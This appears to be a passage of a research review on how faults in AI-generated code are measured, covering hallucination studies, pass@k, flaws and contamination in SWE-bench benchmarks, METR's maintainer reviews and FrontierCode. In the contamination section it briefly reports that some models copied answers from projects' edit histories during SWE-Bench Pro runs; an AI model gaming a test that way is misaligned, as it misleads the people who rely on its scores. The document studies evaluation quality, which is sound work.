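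But the effect is 100% by design, because the researchers discarded every pair in which the altered version ran. They wanted reliable labels for testing models, and the pairs suit that purpose but can't be used to estimate how often hallucinations break generated code. Erfanian and colleagues also left out hallucinations that do not cause an immediate error, and most files that depend on other files in their project. The surrounding code already worked, so it had no ordinary error that could have caused a failure even without the hallucination.

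When models filled the same gaps themselves, they rarely reproduced the planted hallucinations. The best of the 11 models tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, failed on 15.5% of the distinct gaps, but only 1.0% of its answers were closer to the planted version than to the original. The other failures could still include hallucinations in which the model invented a name other than the planted one.

### Trials that reduced hallucinations

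Another approach is to change how the model generates code and see whether correctness improves as hallucinations fall. Liu and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the smallest of their five models. They tested three changes to the prompt:

- Self-Refine, in which the model first explains the requirement and then writes the code;
- chain of thought, in which it reasons step by step before answering;
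- retrieval, in which software searches the project for code that resembles the task and adds it to the prompt.

| Tasks | Prompt | Programs with a hallucination | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Original | 30 of 115 (26.09%) | 61.59% |
| HumanEval | Self-Refine | 16 of 115 (13.91%) | 54.27% |
| HumanEval | Chain of thought | 18 of 115 (15.65%) | 51.83% |
| CoderEval, Python | Original | 62 of 144 (43.06%) | 14.78% |
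| CoderEval, Python | Retrieval | 29 of 144 (20.14%) | 26.52% |

Hallucinations fell by 40% to 53% in all three trials, but pass@1 rose only with retrieval. Annotators labelled hallucinations in random samples of the programs, while the pass rates cover all 164 HumanEval tasks and all 230 Python tasks in CoderEval.

With Self-Refine, the number of HumanEval tasks that the model passed fell from 101 to 89. Liu and colleagues report that 17 tasks went from passing to failing, so 5 must have gone from failing to passing. If the sample is representative, Self-Refine reduced the number of hallucinated programs by about 20 across the whole collection. It can have corrected at most 5 of those programs, so most of them must still have failed, but for a reason other than hallucination.

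In all 17 newly failing tasks, the new prompt broke a program that had no hallucinations to remove. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the limited reasoning ability of such a small model, in which a mistake in an early step carries over into later ones. A larger model might not have this problem, so the drop in pass@1 may be weak evidence about Self-Refine in general.

One of their examples shows a partial improvement. The task was to add up the absolute values of the numbers in a list and multiply the sum by the product of their signs, where the sign of a number is 1, −1 or 0. The original program used the absolute value of the numbers' product instead of the product of their signs. After Self-Refine, the program gave correct answers for any list without a zero, but it did not handle zeros correctly. It therefore still failed the task, and pass@1 did not reflect the improvement.

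Retrieval had the opposite result, raising the number of passing tasks from 34 to 61. It also gave the model much more than correct names. In the example from the previous section, where the model had used `self.my_dict` instead of `self.__order`, the added code included another class's method with largely the same logic as the one the model had to write. Code like that can prevent both an invented name and a wrong loop.

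Neither result isolates the effect of removing hallucinations, because the model wrote a new program each time and could change any part of it, including parts that had been correct. The change in pass@1 is the combined effect of everything the new prompt altered. Someone might conclude from Self-Refine alone that fewer hallucinations make code worse, or from retrieval alone that they make it much better.

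The retrieval trial also raises a problem with the CoderEval results as a whole, because it is hard to remove only the hallucinations by changing the prompt. The original prompts left out the rest of the project, so a model often had to guess. A wrong guess about a variable's name is easy to recognise as a hallucination, but one about whether a list is already sorted may look like an ordinary error, even though it has the same cause. The model or a person needs to see the project to correct the name, and the same information may correct the other guess too.

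### Programs with several faults

Even a precise repair may not change the test result. The function below contains one hallucination and one ordinary error:

```python
def top_k(values, k):
    """Return the k largest values, largest first."""
    ordered = values.sort_descending()   # lists have no such method
    return ordered[:k - 1]               # stops one value short
```

For the list [4, 8, 6] and k = 2, the right answer is [8, 6]. The result depends on which of the two faults somebody repairs:

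| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Crash |
| Invented method only | [8], which is wrong |
| Off-by-one error only | Crash |
| Both | [8, 6], which is right |

Repairing only the hallucination does not make this program pass, because the last line is also wrong. Repairing only the last line does not make it pass either, but repairing both does. The effect of a hallucination therefore depends on what else is wrong with the program, and adding up the effects of individual faults will not always give their combined effect.

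At most 78 of the 1,134 hallucinated programs in Liu and colleagues' study contained more than one hallucination. But the annotators did not mark ordinary errors, so it is unknown how many hallucinated programs also had an off-by-one error or a similar defect.

Miranda-Pena and colleagues asked another model, o3-mini, to fix programs that had stopped with an error, and their results suggest that such combinations are common on some tasks. On DS-1000, the repairs raised the share of GPT-4's programs that ran from 76.8% to 85.3%, but the share that passed their tests rose only from 47.7% to 49.3%. The repairs worked much better on Odex, where the share of GPT-4's programs that ran rose by 10.5 percentage points and the share that passed rose by 8.0 points. These figures do not isolate hallucinations, because the repairs covered every kind of error that stopped a program and o3-mini was free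 to rewrite other lines.

### Blocking one class of fault

Constrained decoding can also prevent certain faults while the model is writing. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) applies it to TypeScript, a version of JavaScript whose compiler checks that each operation receives the right type of value. Each time the model proposes a token, software looks for a way to complete the program without a type error. If it finds none, it rejects the token and the model tries another. This rules out undefined variables and invented methods, but also some ordinary errors, such as a function that can end without returning a value.

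The researchers kept every program that compiled the first time and regenerated only the others under the constraint, which makes the experiment more targeted than prompting again for every task. Compiler errors fell by 74.8% on HumanEval and by 56.0% on MBPP, another collection of short tasks, but pass@1 rose by an average of only 3.5% relative to its previous value. For Gemma 2 27B on HumanEval, pass@1 rose from 69.5% to 71.2%.

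The average gain is small partly because few programs had failed to compile in the first place. The results for those programs alone are more informative:

| Model | Did not compile at first | Compiled after regeneration | Also passed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 35 | 26 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36 | 21 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 170 | 99 | about 15 |

The counts combine both collections, and the last figure for Gemma 2 2B was calculated from its pass rates. Blocking type errors rescued 49% of the Gemma 2 27B programs that had not compiled, but only about 9% of those by Gemma 2 2B. The smaller model's programs probably had more faults, so removing one was seldom enough. This fits the `top_k` example and means an estimate for one model may not apply to another.

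In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with the same six models but applied the constraint to every program from the start. Pass rates fell in nearly every setting. At the setting with the least random token sampling, for example, Qwen2.5 32B passed 82.3% of the HumanEval tasks without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

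They trace the loss to gaps in the checking software, which does not support all of TypeScript and rejects some valid code, such as calls to functions defined later in the program. The model then has to continue with code to which it assigns low probability, and sometimes it produces rambling output until it times out. With a complete checker, which they tested only for syntax, constrained decoding improved correctness by between 2.5% for a 32B model and 54% for a 2B model. The two experiments used largely the same method to block the same faults but reached opposite results, mainly because one of them did not change programs that already compiled.

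Blocking an invented feature can also leave the underlying error in place. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues restricted models to documented library features, one program for a horizontal plot dropped an argument that the plotting library rejects. The new arguments were all valid, but the program was still wrong.

### Repairing one fault at a time

Comparing each program with a minimally repaired copy would answer the causal question more directly. Researchers would start from generated programs with labelled hallucinations, including some that pass their tests. A programmer who has not seen the test results would change only the labelled passage, and only as much as needed to remove the conflict. The researchers would then run both versions on the same tests. The share of programs that go from failing to passing, minus the share that go from passing to failing, is the effect of removing the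 hallucination. Testing a copy with only the ordinary errors repaired, and another with both kinds of fault repaired, would show how often the faults mask each other.

None of the experiments described above did this. Although Erfanian and colleagues changed a single element, they did so by adding faults to working code. This shows what a fault can do alone, but not how much a real program would gain from repairing it. For example, the invented method in `top_k` would break a correct version of the function every time, but removing it from the generated version would not make that version pass.

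Paired repairs would be easy for undefined variables and most invented functions, where the passage is short and the right replacement is usually clear. They would be much harder for the 429 passages whose behaviour conflicted with the task. If a program solves the wrong problem, repairing it may mean writing a new one, and the comparison then has the same weakness as the trials with new prompts. For code from a larger project, the programmer would also have to look up the right name without using what they learn to correct anything else.

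The same design could measure efficiency and maintainability. Two versions of a program that differ in one passage share most of the factors that influence running time. Researchers could start with the 73 statements that ran without affecting the output, delete each one, check that the results stay the same and time both versions on large inputs. For maintainability, they could give each version to a different group of programmers and ask both groups to make the same change.

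## Running generated code against tests

Most researchers run each generated program unmodified against a set of tests and report the share that pass, because repairing faults one at a time is slow. They can easily repeat this for every new model without reviewing the code manually. But the pass rate combines the effects of all the faults that the tests expose, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a hallucination or any other single fault.

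### How a benchmark scores code

HumanEval is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many models. Its scoring software adds a model's function to a file of tests and runs the file.

Testing coding agents requires larger tasks, which SWE-bench takes from real projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or change request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A person resolved the issue in a pull request, which supplies the reference solution and the tests. Most published scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks in 2024 to remove those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

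The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark itself. A run, as Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* and OpenAI describe it, has five steps:

1. Software restores the project to its state before the human fix and deletes the later history, which contains the solution.
2. The agent reads the issue, explores the project and edits files. It has no network access and cannot see the tests that will decide its score.
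3. The agent submits its edits as a patch, which is a list of changes to the project's files.
4. The software runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so it shows whether the patch resolves the issue. The second passed both before and after, so it shows whether the patch broke something else.
5. The task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes.

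The score also depends on the software around the model. When Epoch AI upgraded its agent software, test environments and token limits in February 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly. Epoch AI also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they do not run reliably on its machines. Two published scores for the same model can therefore differ.

### The pass@k formula

Models choose tokens partly at random, so a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. For HumanEval, Chen and colleagues therefore used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers passes. To estimate it, researchers generate n answers to a task, where n is at least k, and count the c answers that pass:

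pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n answers. C(n − c, k) counts the choices that contain only failing answers, so the fraction is the probability that all k answers fail. If 3 of 10 answers pass:

- pass@1 = 1 − C(7, 1) / C(10, 1) = 1 − 7/10 = 0.30;
- pass@5 = 1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 0.92.

If fewer than k answers fail, every choice of k answers includes a passing one and the result is 1. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

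A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k, would give 0.83 for k = 5. Its estimates are too low on average because it allows the same failing answer to be drawn more than once.

Pass@5 is higher than pass@1 only for tasks that the model solves on some attempts but not others. Suppose one model passes with 3 of 10 answers on every task, while another always solves the same 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.30, but pass@5 is 0.92 for the first and 0.30 for the second. The first model's higher pass@5 helps users only if they can identify a correct answer among the five.

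### Wrong code that passes

Tests can pass incorrect code (a false positive), usually because they are too weak. They can also fail correct code (a false negative), usually because they require something the task did not mention.

Tests can fail correct programs and pass wrong ones, and these two errors can partly cancel out in the pass rate. Suppose 60 of 100 programs are correct, but 6 of those fail and 8 of the 40 wrong ones pass. The pass rate is 62%, close to the true 60%, even though the test result is wrong for 14 programs.

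Weak tests were already a problem on HumanEval. In 2023 the EvalPlus project created HumanEval+, a version with about 80 times as many tests, and showed that the original tests were insufficient (Yu, Cao and colleagues, *SWE-ABS*, 2026).

SWE-bench had a gap of its own. Its scoring software ran only the test files that the human pull request had changed, so a patch could break another part of the project without failing. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, took 877 patches by three coding agents that had passed on SWE-bench Verified and checked them in three stages:

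- They ran all the tests in each project. On these, 68 patches (7.8%) failed a test that the reference solution passed.
- They had GPT-4o-mini write new tests that would pass with the generated patch and fail with the reference solution, or the reverse. It succeeded for 260 patches (29.6%), which must therefore behave differently from the reference in some situation.
- They inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They could not decide about the other 51, because the issue did not specify the behaviour in question.

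If the 77 are typical, about 11% of the passing patches were wrong, which would have inflated the agents' scores by about 6 percentage points. This estimate counts the undecided patches as right. Counting them all as wrong would raise the share to about 31%, so the estimate depends heavily on requirements that nobody wrote down. Both figures include 23 patches that only the projects' own tests caught, but exclude any wrong patches that neither those tests nor GPT-4o-mini's tests exposed.

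One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy raises an error if a point has imaginary coordinates, but when a user switched off automatic evaluation, it also raised one for ordinary points such as (1, 2). The agent's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the unwanted error and passed the tests, but SymPy would then accept imaginary coordinates too. The human developer had corrected the check instead.

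Another SymPy patch was meant to catch an error of type `SympifyError`, a name the code had not defined. It passed the tests because none of them caused an error at that point. Liu and colleagues would count the undefined name as a hallucination.

Yu and colleagues built stronger tests for all 500 tasks. GPT-5 first wrote tests for code that the human fix affected but existing tests did not reach. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and a new test to catch each one. The researchers ran the stronger tests on 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents at the end of 2025, and 2,184 (19.78%) failed. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

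In one task, for the web framework Django, the agent had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable. Python accepts only text as the value of such a variable. The two versions below are simplified:

```python
# 25 of the generated patches
env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd

# reference solution
env["PGPASSWORD"] = str(passwd)
```

The original test used the password `secret`, which is already text, so both versions passed. If the password is stored as a number, the first version crashes. The new test checks specifically for this omission, so its result, unlike an overall pass rate, can be traced to one fault.

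It is debatable whether all 25 patches deserve to fail. The issue, as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, and a maintainer might consider them a mistake by the user. The researchers found that some of their new tests were too strict in 53 of the 500 tasks, and they corrected these tests before calculating the results above. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15%. This estimate is safer, but it also relies on the researchers' judgement of which tests were fair.

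The estimates of 11% and 20% come from different agents and rules. Wang and colleagues left two thirds of the patches they inspected undecided, whereas every patch either passes or fails a test. Both studies suggest that a noticeable share of "solved" tasks were not solved, but neither establishes an exact rate.

### Right code that fails

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 by calculation from the percentages:

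- in 49 tasks, the tests required a particular implementation, so other valid solutions failed;
- in 26 tasks, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention;
- 7 tasks had other problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 tended to fail, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of all 500, and the full share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362. Even this minimum is above the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

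One flawed task involved Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue called for diagrams that take account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human developer happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests can check its behavior.

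This also affects attempts to count hallucinations automatically. Miranda-Pena and colleagues, for instance, treated a failed import as one sign of a hallucination, so a correct Pylint patch could count as hallucinated because it lacks a function that was never requested.

In a second example, a human pull request fixed three problems in a SymPy function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task description covered only one, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

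OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best pass rate on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

Later in 2026 OpenAI audited the new benchmark too, and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision and labelled 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were broken according to their labels (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%, which does not include any faults in the 445 tasks that the filter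 did not flag.

Some of these faults let incomplete code pass rather than making correct code fail. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests covered too little of the requested feature. The agents' review gave this label to only 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole benchmark, looked for tasks that were impossible to solve as written and estimated their share at 15–24%.

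The tests for the harder SWE-Bench Pro tasks were no better at catching wrong code than those for SWE-bench Verified. When Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for a sample of 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.46 percentage points, compared with 14.56 on SWE-bench Verified.

The two benchmarks have the same weakness because both take their tests from pull requests. A developer writes such tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. Other valid solutions may therefore fail the tests, and the issue may leave out information that the people involved already knew.

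### Contamination

Contamination means a model's training data included the benchmark's tasks or solutions. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable to this because its projects, issues and human fixes are all public. A contaminated model may pass a task by recalling a fix it could not have worked out.

OpenAI tested for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Given only the identifier of one Django task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the wording of the issue and the exact fix to a rule for valid usernames. Such answers are good evidence that the models were trained on these tasks, but they don't show how much contamination raised the models' scores.

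Contamination can also hide a flawed test. One Django task could be solved only by adding a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that Django had introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and it took into account hidden tests that would check the new behaviour. In all, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

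If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no system could score above 83.6% on SWE-benchVerified, but Kadam reports that the leading system reached 97.00% by 1 September 2026. If that figure covers all 500 tasks, the system failed only 15 and must have passed at least 67 of the 82. The score alone doesn't show whether the system remembered the solutions or guessed the unstated requirements correctly, or whether the engineers overestimated how hard some of the tasks were.

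An agent can also find the solution during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied answers from the projects' edit histories. Epoch AI prevents this kind of copying by deleting that history and blocking network access, but this doesn't affect solutions a model learned in training.

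A stronger safeguard is to use tasks written after the model's training data ended. Kadam compared ten techniques for improving code quality and found that almost all of them lowered pass@1 on HumanEval+ for the two most accurate models, in one case by 9.94 percentage points. On programming contests held after the training data ended, none of the techniques clearly changed correctness. Kadam considers HumanEval+ likely to be contaminated and attributes much of the loss to that benchmark. The techniques may have led the models away from memorised answers. A researcher who used only HumanEval+ might have concluded that improving readability makes code less correct.

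### Saturation and newer benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified six months before the leading score reached 97.00%. The table shows percentages that R&D World (2026) collected in June from the developers' own documents.

| Benchmark | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
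|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 | not given |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 | 83.4 |

The half-point gap between the first two models on SWE-bench Verified amounts to two or three tasks, far fewer than the benchmark's flawed tasks. The gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 is about 35 tasks and is harder to dismiss, but it may partly reflect how much of the benchmark each model had memorized.

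No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. Kadam lists several that are now common in announcements of new models, including DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode. Terminal-Bench, in which an agent completes tasks by typing commands, has gone through several versions, and scores on different versions are not comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 among the model's headline results, while other evaluators were still reporting version 2.1 in September 2026.

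Some failures on these benchmarks are refusals rather than faulty code. Claude Fable 5.1 refuses some tasks that resemble cyberattacks or dangerous biology, so Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) passed those tasks on to older Claude models. With their help it scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but only 79.03% when every task that needed help counted as a failure. Refusals may also account for some of the gap between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in the table. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

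Some organisations combine several benchmarks into an index so that the flaws of any one affect the result less. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 led the Coding Agent Index with 70 points in September 2026, followed by GPT-6 Astra and three other models at about 67. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Fable 5.1 also scored higher than Astra on Epoch AI's software engineering index, with 167 points to 164. Each index has its own scale, so 70 points does not mean that 70% of the programs were correct. The scores predate Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

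An index is convenient for ranking models but gives even less information about faulty code than a pass rate does. A two-point change could come from fewer invented functions, fewer incomplete solutions or better use of the command line.

### What a pass rate leaves out

Every failure lowers a pass rate by the same amount. Among the wrong patches that Wang and colleagues found, one added a duplicate entry to a list of database fields, and another made a machine-learning function stop with an error for some valid settings. Under stricter tests, each would count as one failure, and so would a patch that deleted a user's data. A patch that fixes nearly everything but fails one test also gets the same score as a patch that does nothing. Someone deciding whether to use a model needs to know how much harm its failures would do, which depends on where the code will run.

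The score also does not show what kind of fault a patch has. Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the newly rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had logic errors, 35 were incomplete fixes, and 14 had simpler faults, such as a value of the wrong type or a loop that stopped one step early. Their categories do not separate hallucinations from ordinary errors.

Tests also affect the mix of faults that researchers see. These 100 patches had already passed the original tests, which would have removed most patches that crash immediately. The rarity of simple faults among them therefore doesn't show that such faults are rare in generated code, although Yu and colleagues take it as a sign that current models have largely overcome them.

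Tests also miss any quality they do not check. Kadam ran leading agents on SusVibes, a benchmark that tests both function and security. On about four in ten tasks, the agents wrote code that worked but was insecure, and this code would have passed ordinary tests.

Code can also pass its tests and still be slow or hard to maintain. The `has_duplicate` function in the first section would pass a thousand more tests on short lists, and none would reveal its slow loop or misleading variable name. Timing the function on a large input would expose the loop. Judging the variable name requires human reviewers, whose decisions are the basis of METR's review of passing patches and of FrontierCode.

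## Maintainers' reviews of code that passes its tests

In a real project, a patch that passes every test still needs a maintainer's approval. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would approve patches from SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written ones, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests.

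### How METR ran the reviews

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, a documentation generator, and one on pytest, a testing tool. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The models' pass rates on the 95 tasks were close to their rates on the whole benchmark, so the sample was probably not unusually easy or hard. Most of the changes were small, and the human patches altered about 17 lines on average.

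METR's main analysis counts a patch that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected, so the maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed. The 296 patches probably include 31 failing ones that METR used for a separate check. The maintainers worked on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. METR did not tell them who or what had written a patch, but they may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code can have recognisable patterns and the human patches were already part of their projects.

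METR also made allowances for the agents by removing leftover debugging files from their patches and asking the maintainers not to object to missing tests, since the agents' instructions had not called for proper tests.

### Correcting for noise in the reviews

The maintainers accepted only 32 (68%) of the 47 human patches, even though all 47 had once been merged. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a particular patch is unacceptable. Maintainers have different tastes, and a project's standards can change over time. The maintainers also rated about 85% of the human patches as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so about half or more of the patches they rejected must have been that close.

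To allow for this noise, METR divides the acceptance rate for AI-written patches by the rate for human ones:

corrected merge rate = raw merge rate / 0.68

If maintainers accept patches for 34% of a model's tasks and accept 68% of human patches, the model's corrected rate is 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The same correction leaves the test score unchanged, because every human patch passes the tests.

Across the five models, the average test score was 34.9 percentage points above the raw merge rate and 24.2 points above the corrected one. The underlying averages follow from these two gaps. The correction adds 34.9 − 24.2 = 10.7 points, and dividing by 0.68 raises any rate by 47%, so the raw merge rate must have been about 10.7 / 0.47 ≈ 23%. That gives these approximate averages:

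- patches that passed the tests: 58% of tasks;
- patches that maintainers accepted: 23%;
- corrected merge rate: 33%.

The maintainers therefore accepted about 39% of the AI-written patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The correction assumes that maintainers accept 68% of good patches, whoever wrote them, and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, a raw rate of 34% would mean that only 41% were good, since 0.41 × 0.68 + 0.59 × 0.10 ≈ 0.34, and the corrected rates would be too high. The corrected rates would be too low if maintainers recognised some of the human patches and approved them for that reason.

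The human baseline is also imprecise because it rests on only 47 patches. By a standard calculation, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. A raw merge rate of 34% would be corrected to 63% at the low end of that range and 43% at the high end. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Even so, it is unlikely to explain the gap between merge rates and test scores. With a baseline of 54%, the average corrected merge rate would still be only about 42%, well below the 58% test score.

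When METR counted a patch as a success if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' corrected scores were again roughly half their test scores. Rejections over minor details therefore do not explain the gap either.

METR's assumption that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the tests is a weaker point. METR checked it with the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and OpenAI audited the same benchmark and found many tasks whose tests reject valid solutions. If the tests often rejected valid patches in METR's sample, the true merge rates would be higher than reported.

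### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

For each rejection, the maintainers recorded a main reason:

- core functionality, if the patch did not resolve the issue or had bugs;
- breakage elsewhere, if it damaged other parts of the project;
- code quality, if it was verbose, for instance, or did not follow the project's standards.

When maintainers reject a patch because its core functionality fails, incorrect code has passed the tests, as it did in the patches that Wang and colleagues examined. Patches that break other code are also incorrect, but the fault is in code they were not supposed to affect, where SWE-bench's tests can miss it. Rejections for code quality mostly concern maintainability.

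METR had no category for slow code. A maintainer could have objected to it under another heading, but nobody timed the code during the reviews, so the results provide little evidence about efficiency.

The mix of reasons for rejecting patches changed from one model to the next. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on many more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches with faults in core functionality. Claude 4 Opus passed on 60 tasks, up from 51, but maintainers accepted hardly any more patches. On many tasks, they rejected its passing patch only for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on just three more tasks than Claude 4 Opus and improved mostly in code quality.

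GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 tasks, almost the same number as the two newest Claude models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

Quality problems were probably more common than the recorded reasons suggest. Maintainers recorded only one main reason for each patch, so a maintainer who found a bug in badly organised code would probably have recorded the bug.

The maintainers' reasons link a kind of fault to a decision, but the study measures each patch as a whole. Nobody fixed the fault a maintainer named and resubmitted the patch, so it is unknown how many patches would have been accepted after one correction. The categories also mix hallucinations with ordinary errors.

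### The limits of METR's study

Each agent had one attempt and received no review comments. Human developers usually revise a pull request after a review, and the human patches in the study were the versions the projects finally merged. METR therefore does not present the results as a fair comparison between AI and people, or as evidence that the agents could not have satisfied the maintainers. It thinks better prompting would probably solve many of the quality problems.

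The maintainers also lacked the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, because METR could not keep those checks working on old versions of the projects. METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests, but the maintainers had no style checker to point out small style violations. In ordinary work, an agent could run a style checker and correct the violations before a maintainer saw them.

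The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for the models of late 2026. The study also offers only weak evidence about whether the gap was growing. The table shows how the results change depending on which data are included. The last column shows how much faster test scores rose than corrected merge rates, in points per year, with the standard error.

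| Data included | Average gap, in points | Difference in yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 24.2 | 9.6 (± 5.5) |
| Only models that were the best when released | 20.6 | 4.1 (± 12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 (± 10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 (± 7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 (± 10.5) |

The gap is large in every row. The difference in yearly improvement is small relative to its standard error for the best models, and it is negative for scikit-learn, where merge rates rose faster than test scores.

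METR also expressed the gap as a difference in task length, by estimating how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant being accepted by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks do not vary much in length.

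### How FrontierCode turns a review into criteria

METR's method requires a maintainer to review every patch. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, instead had maintainers write down their standards once for each task, so that software could apply them to any number of patches. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting benchmark, which had 150 tasks in its first version. More than 20 open-source developers built the tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task.

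The agent receives a short description of the task and the project's general rules for testing and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. Software then checks the patch against the maintainer's list of criteria:

| Subject of the criterion | Check |
|---|---|
| Whether the patch solves the problem | Tests that the agent has not seen |
| Damage to other features, build errors, style rules | Commands that must finish without an error |
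| The agent's own tests | A run on the original code, where they must fail |
| Scope of the changes | Limits on which files and how many lines may change |
| Readability and project conventions | A rating by a language model |

Some criteria are blocking, meaning a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. These can cover correctness, speed or scope. Non-blocking criteria cover flaws a maintainer might comment on but tolerate, such as an awkward name. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Any other patch gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

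If the blocking criteria for a task carry 70% of the weight, readability 20% and type safety 10%, a patch that fails only on readability scores 80%. A patch that breaks one existing feature scores zero, however well written it is.

Lu and colleagues also report a pass rate, the share of patches that meet all the blocking criteria. This rate can't be lower than the average score, because a patch that fails scores zero and one that passes scores at most 100%. If four of ten patches pass and score 80% each, the pass rate is 40% and the average score is 32%. A FrontierCode score can therefore understate the share of patches that would be mergeable by the benchmark's own standard.

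The check on the agent's own tests is meant to expose tests that would pass whether or not the patch worked. Suppose the function `average` crashes when it receives an empty list, and the task is to make it return 0 instead. An agent might write either of these tests:

```python
def test_empty_list():
    assert average([]) == 0        # fails on the original code

def test_two_numbers():
    assert average([2, 4]) == 3    # passes on the original code
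```

Only the first test shows a maintainer whether the problem has been solved. The check has a loophole, though, because any test that calls a function added by the patch will fail on the original code, even if the test checks nothing useful about the function's result.

The limits on scope address the tendency to edit more than the task requires. A criterion can forbid changes to certain files or cap the number of added lines. A language model can also check that an edit stays within a particular function.

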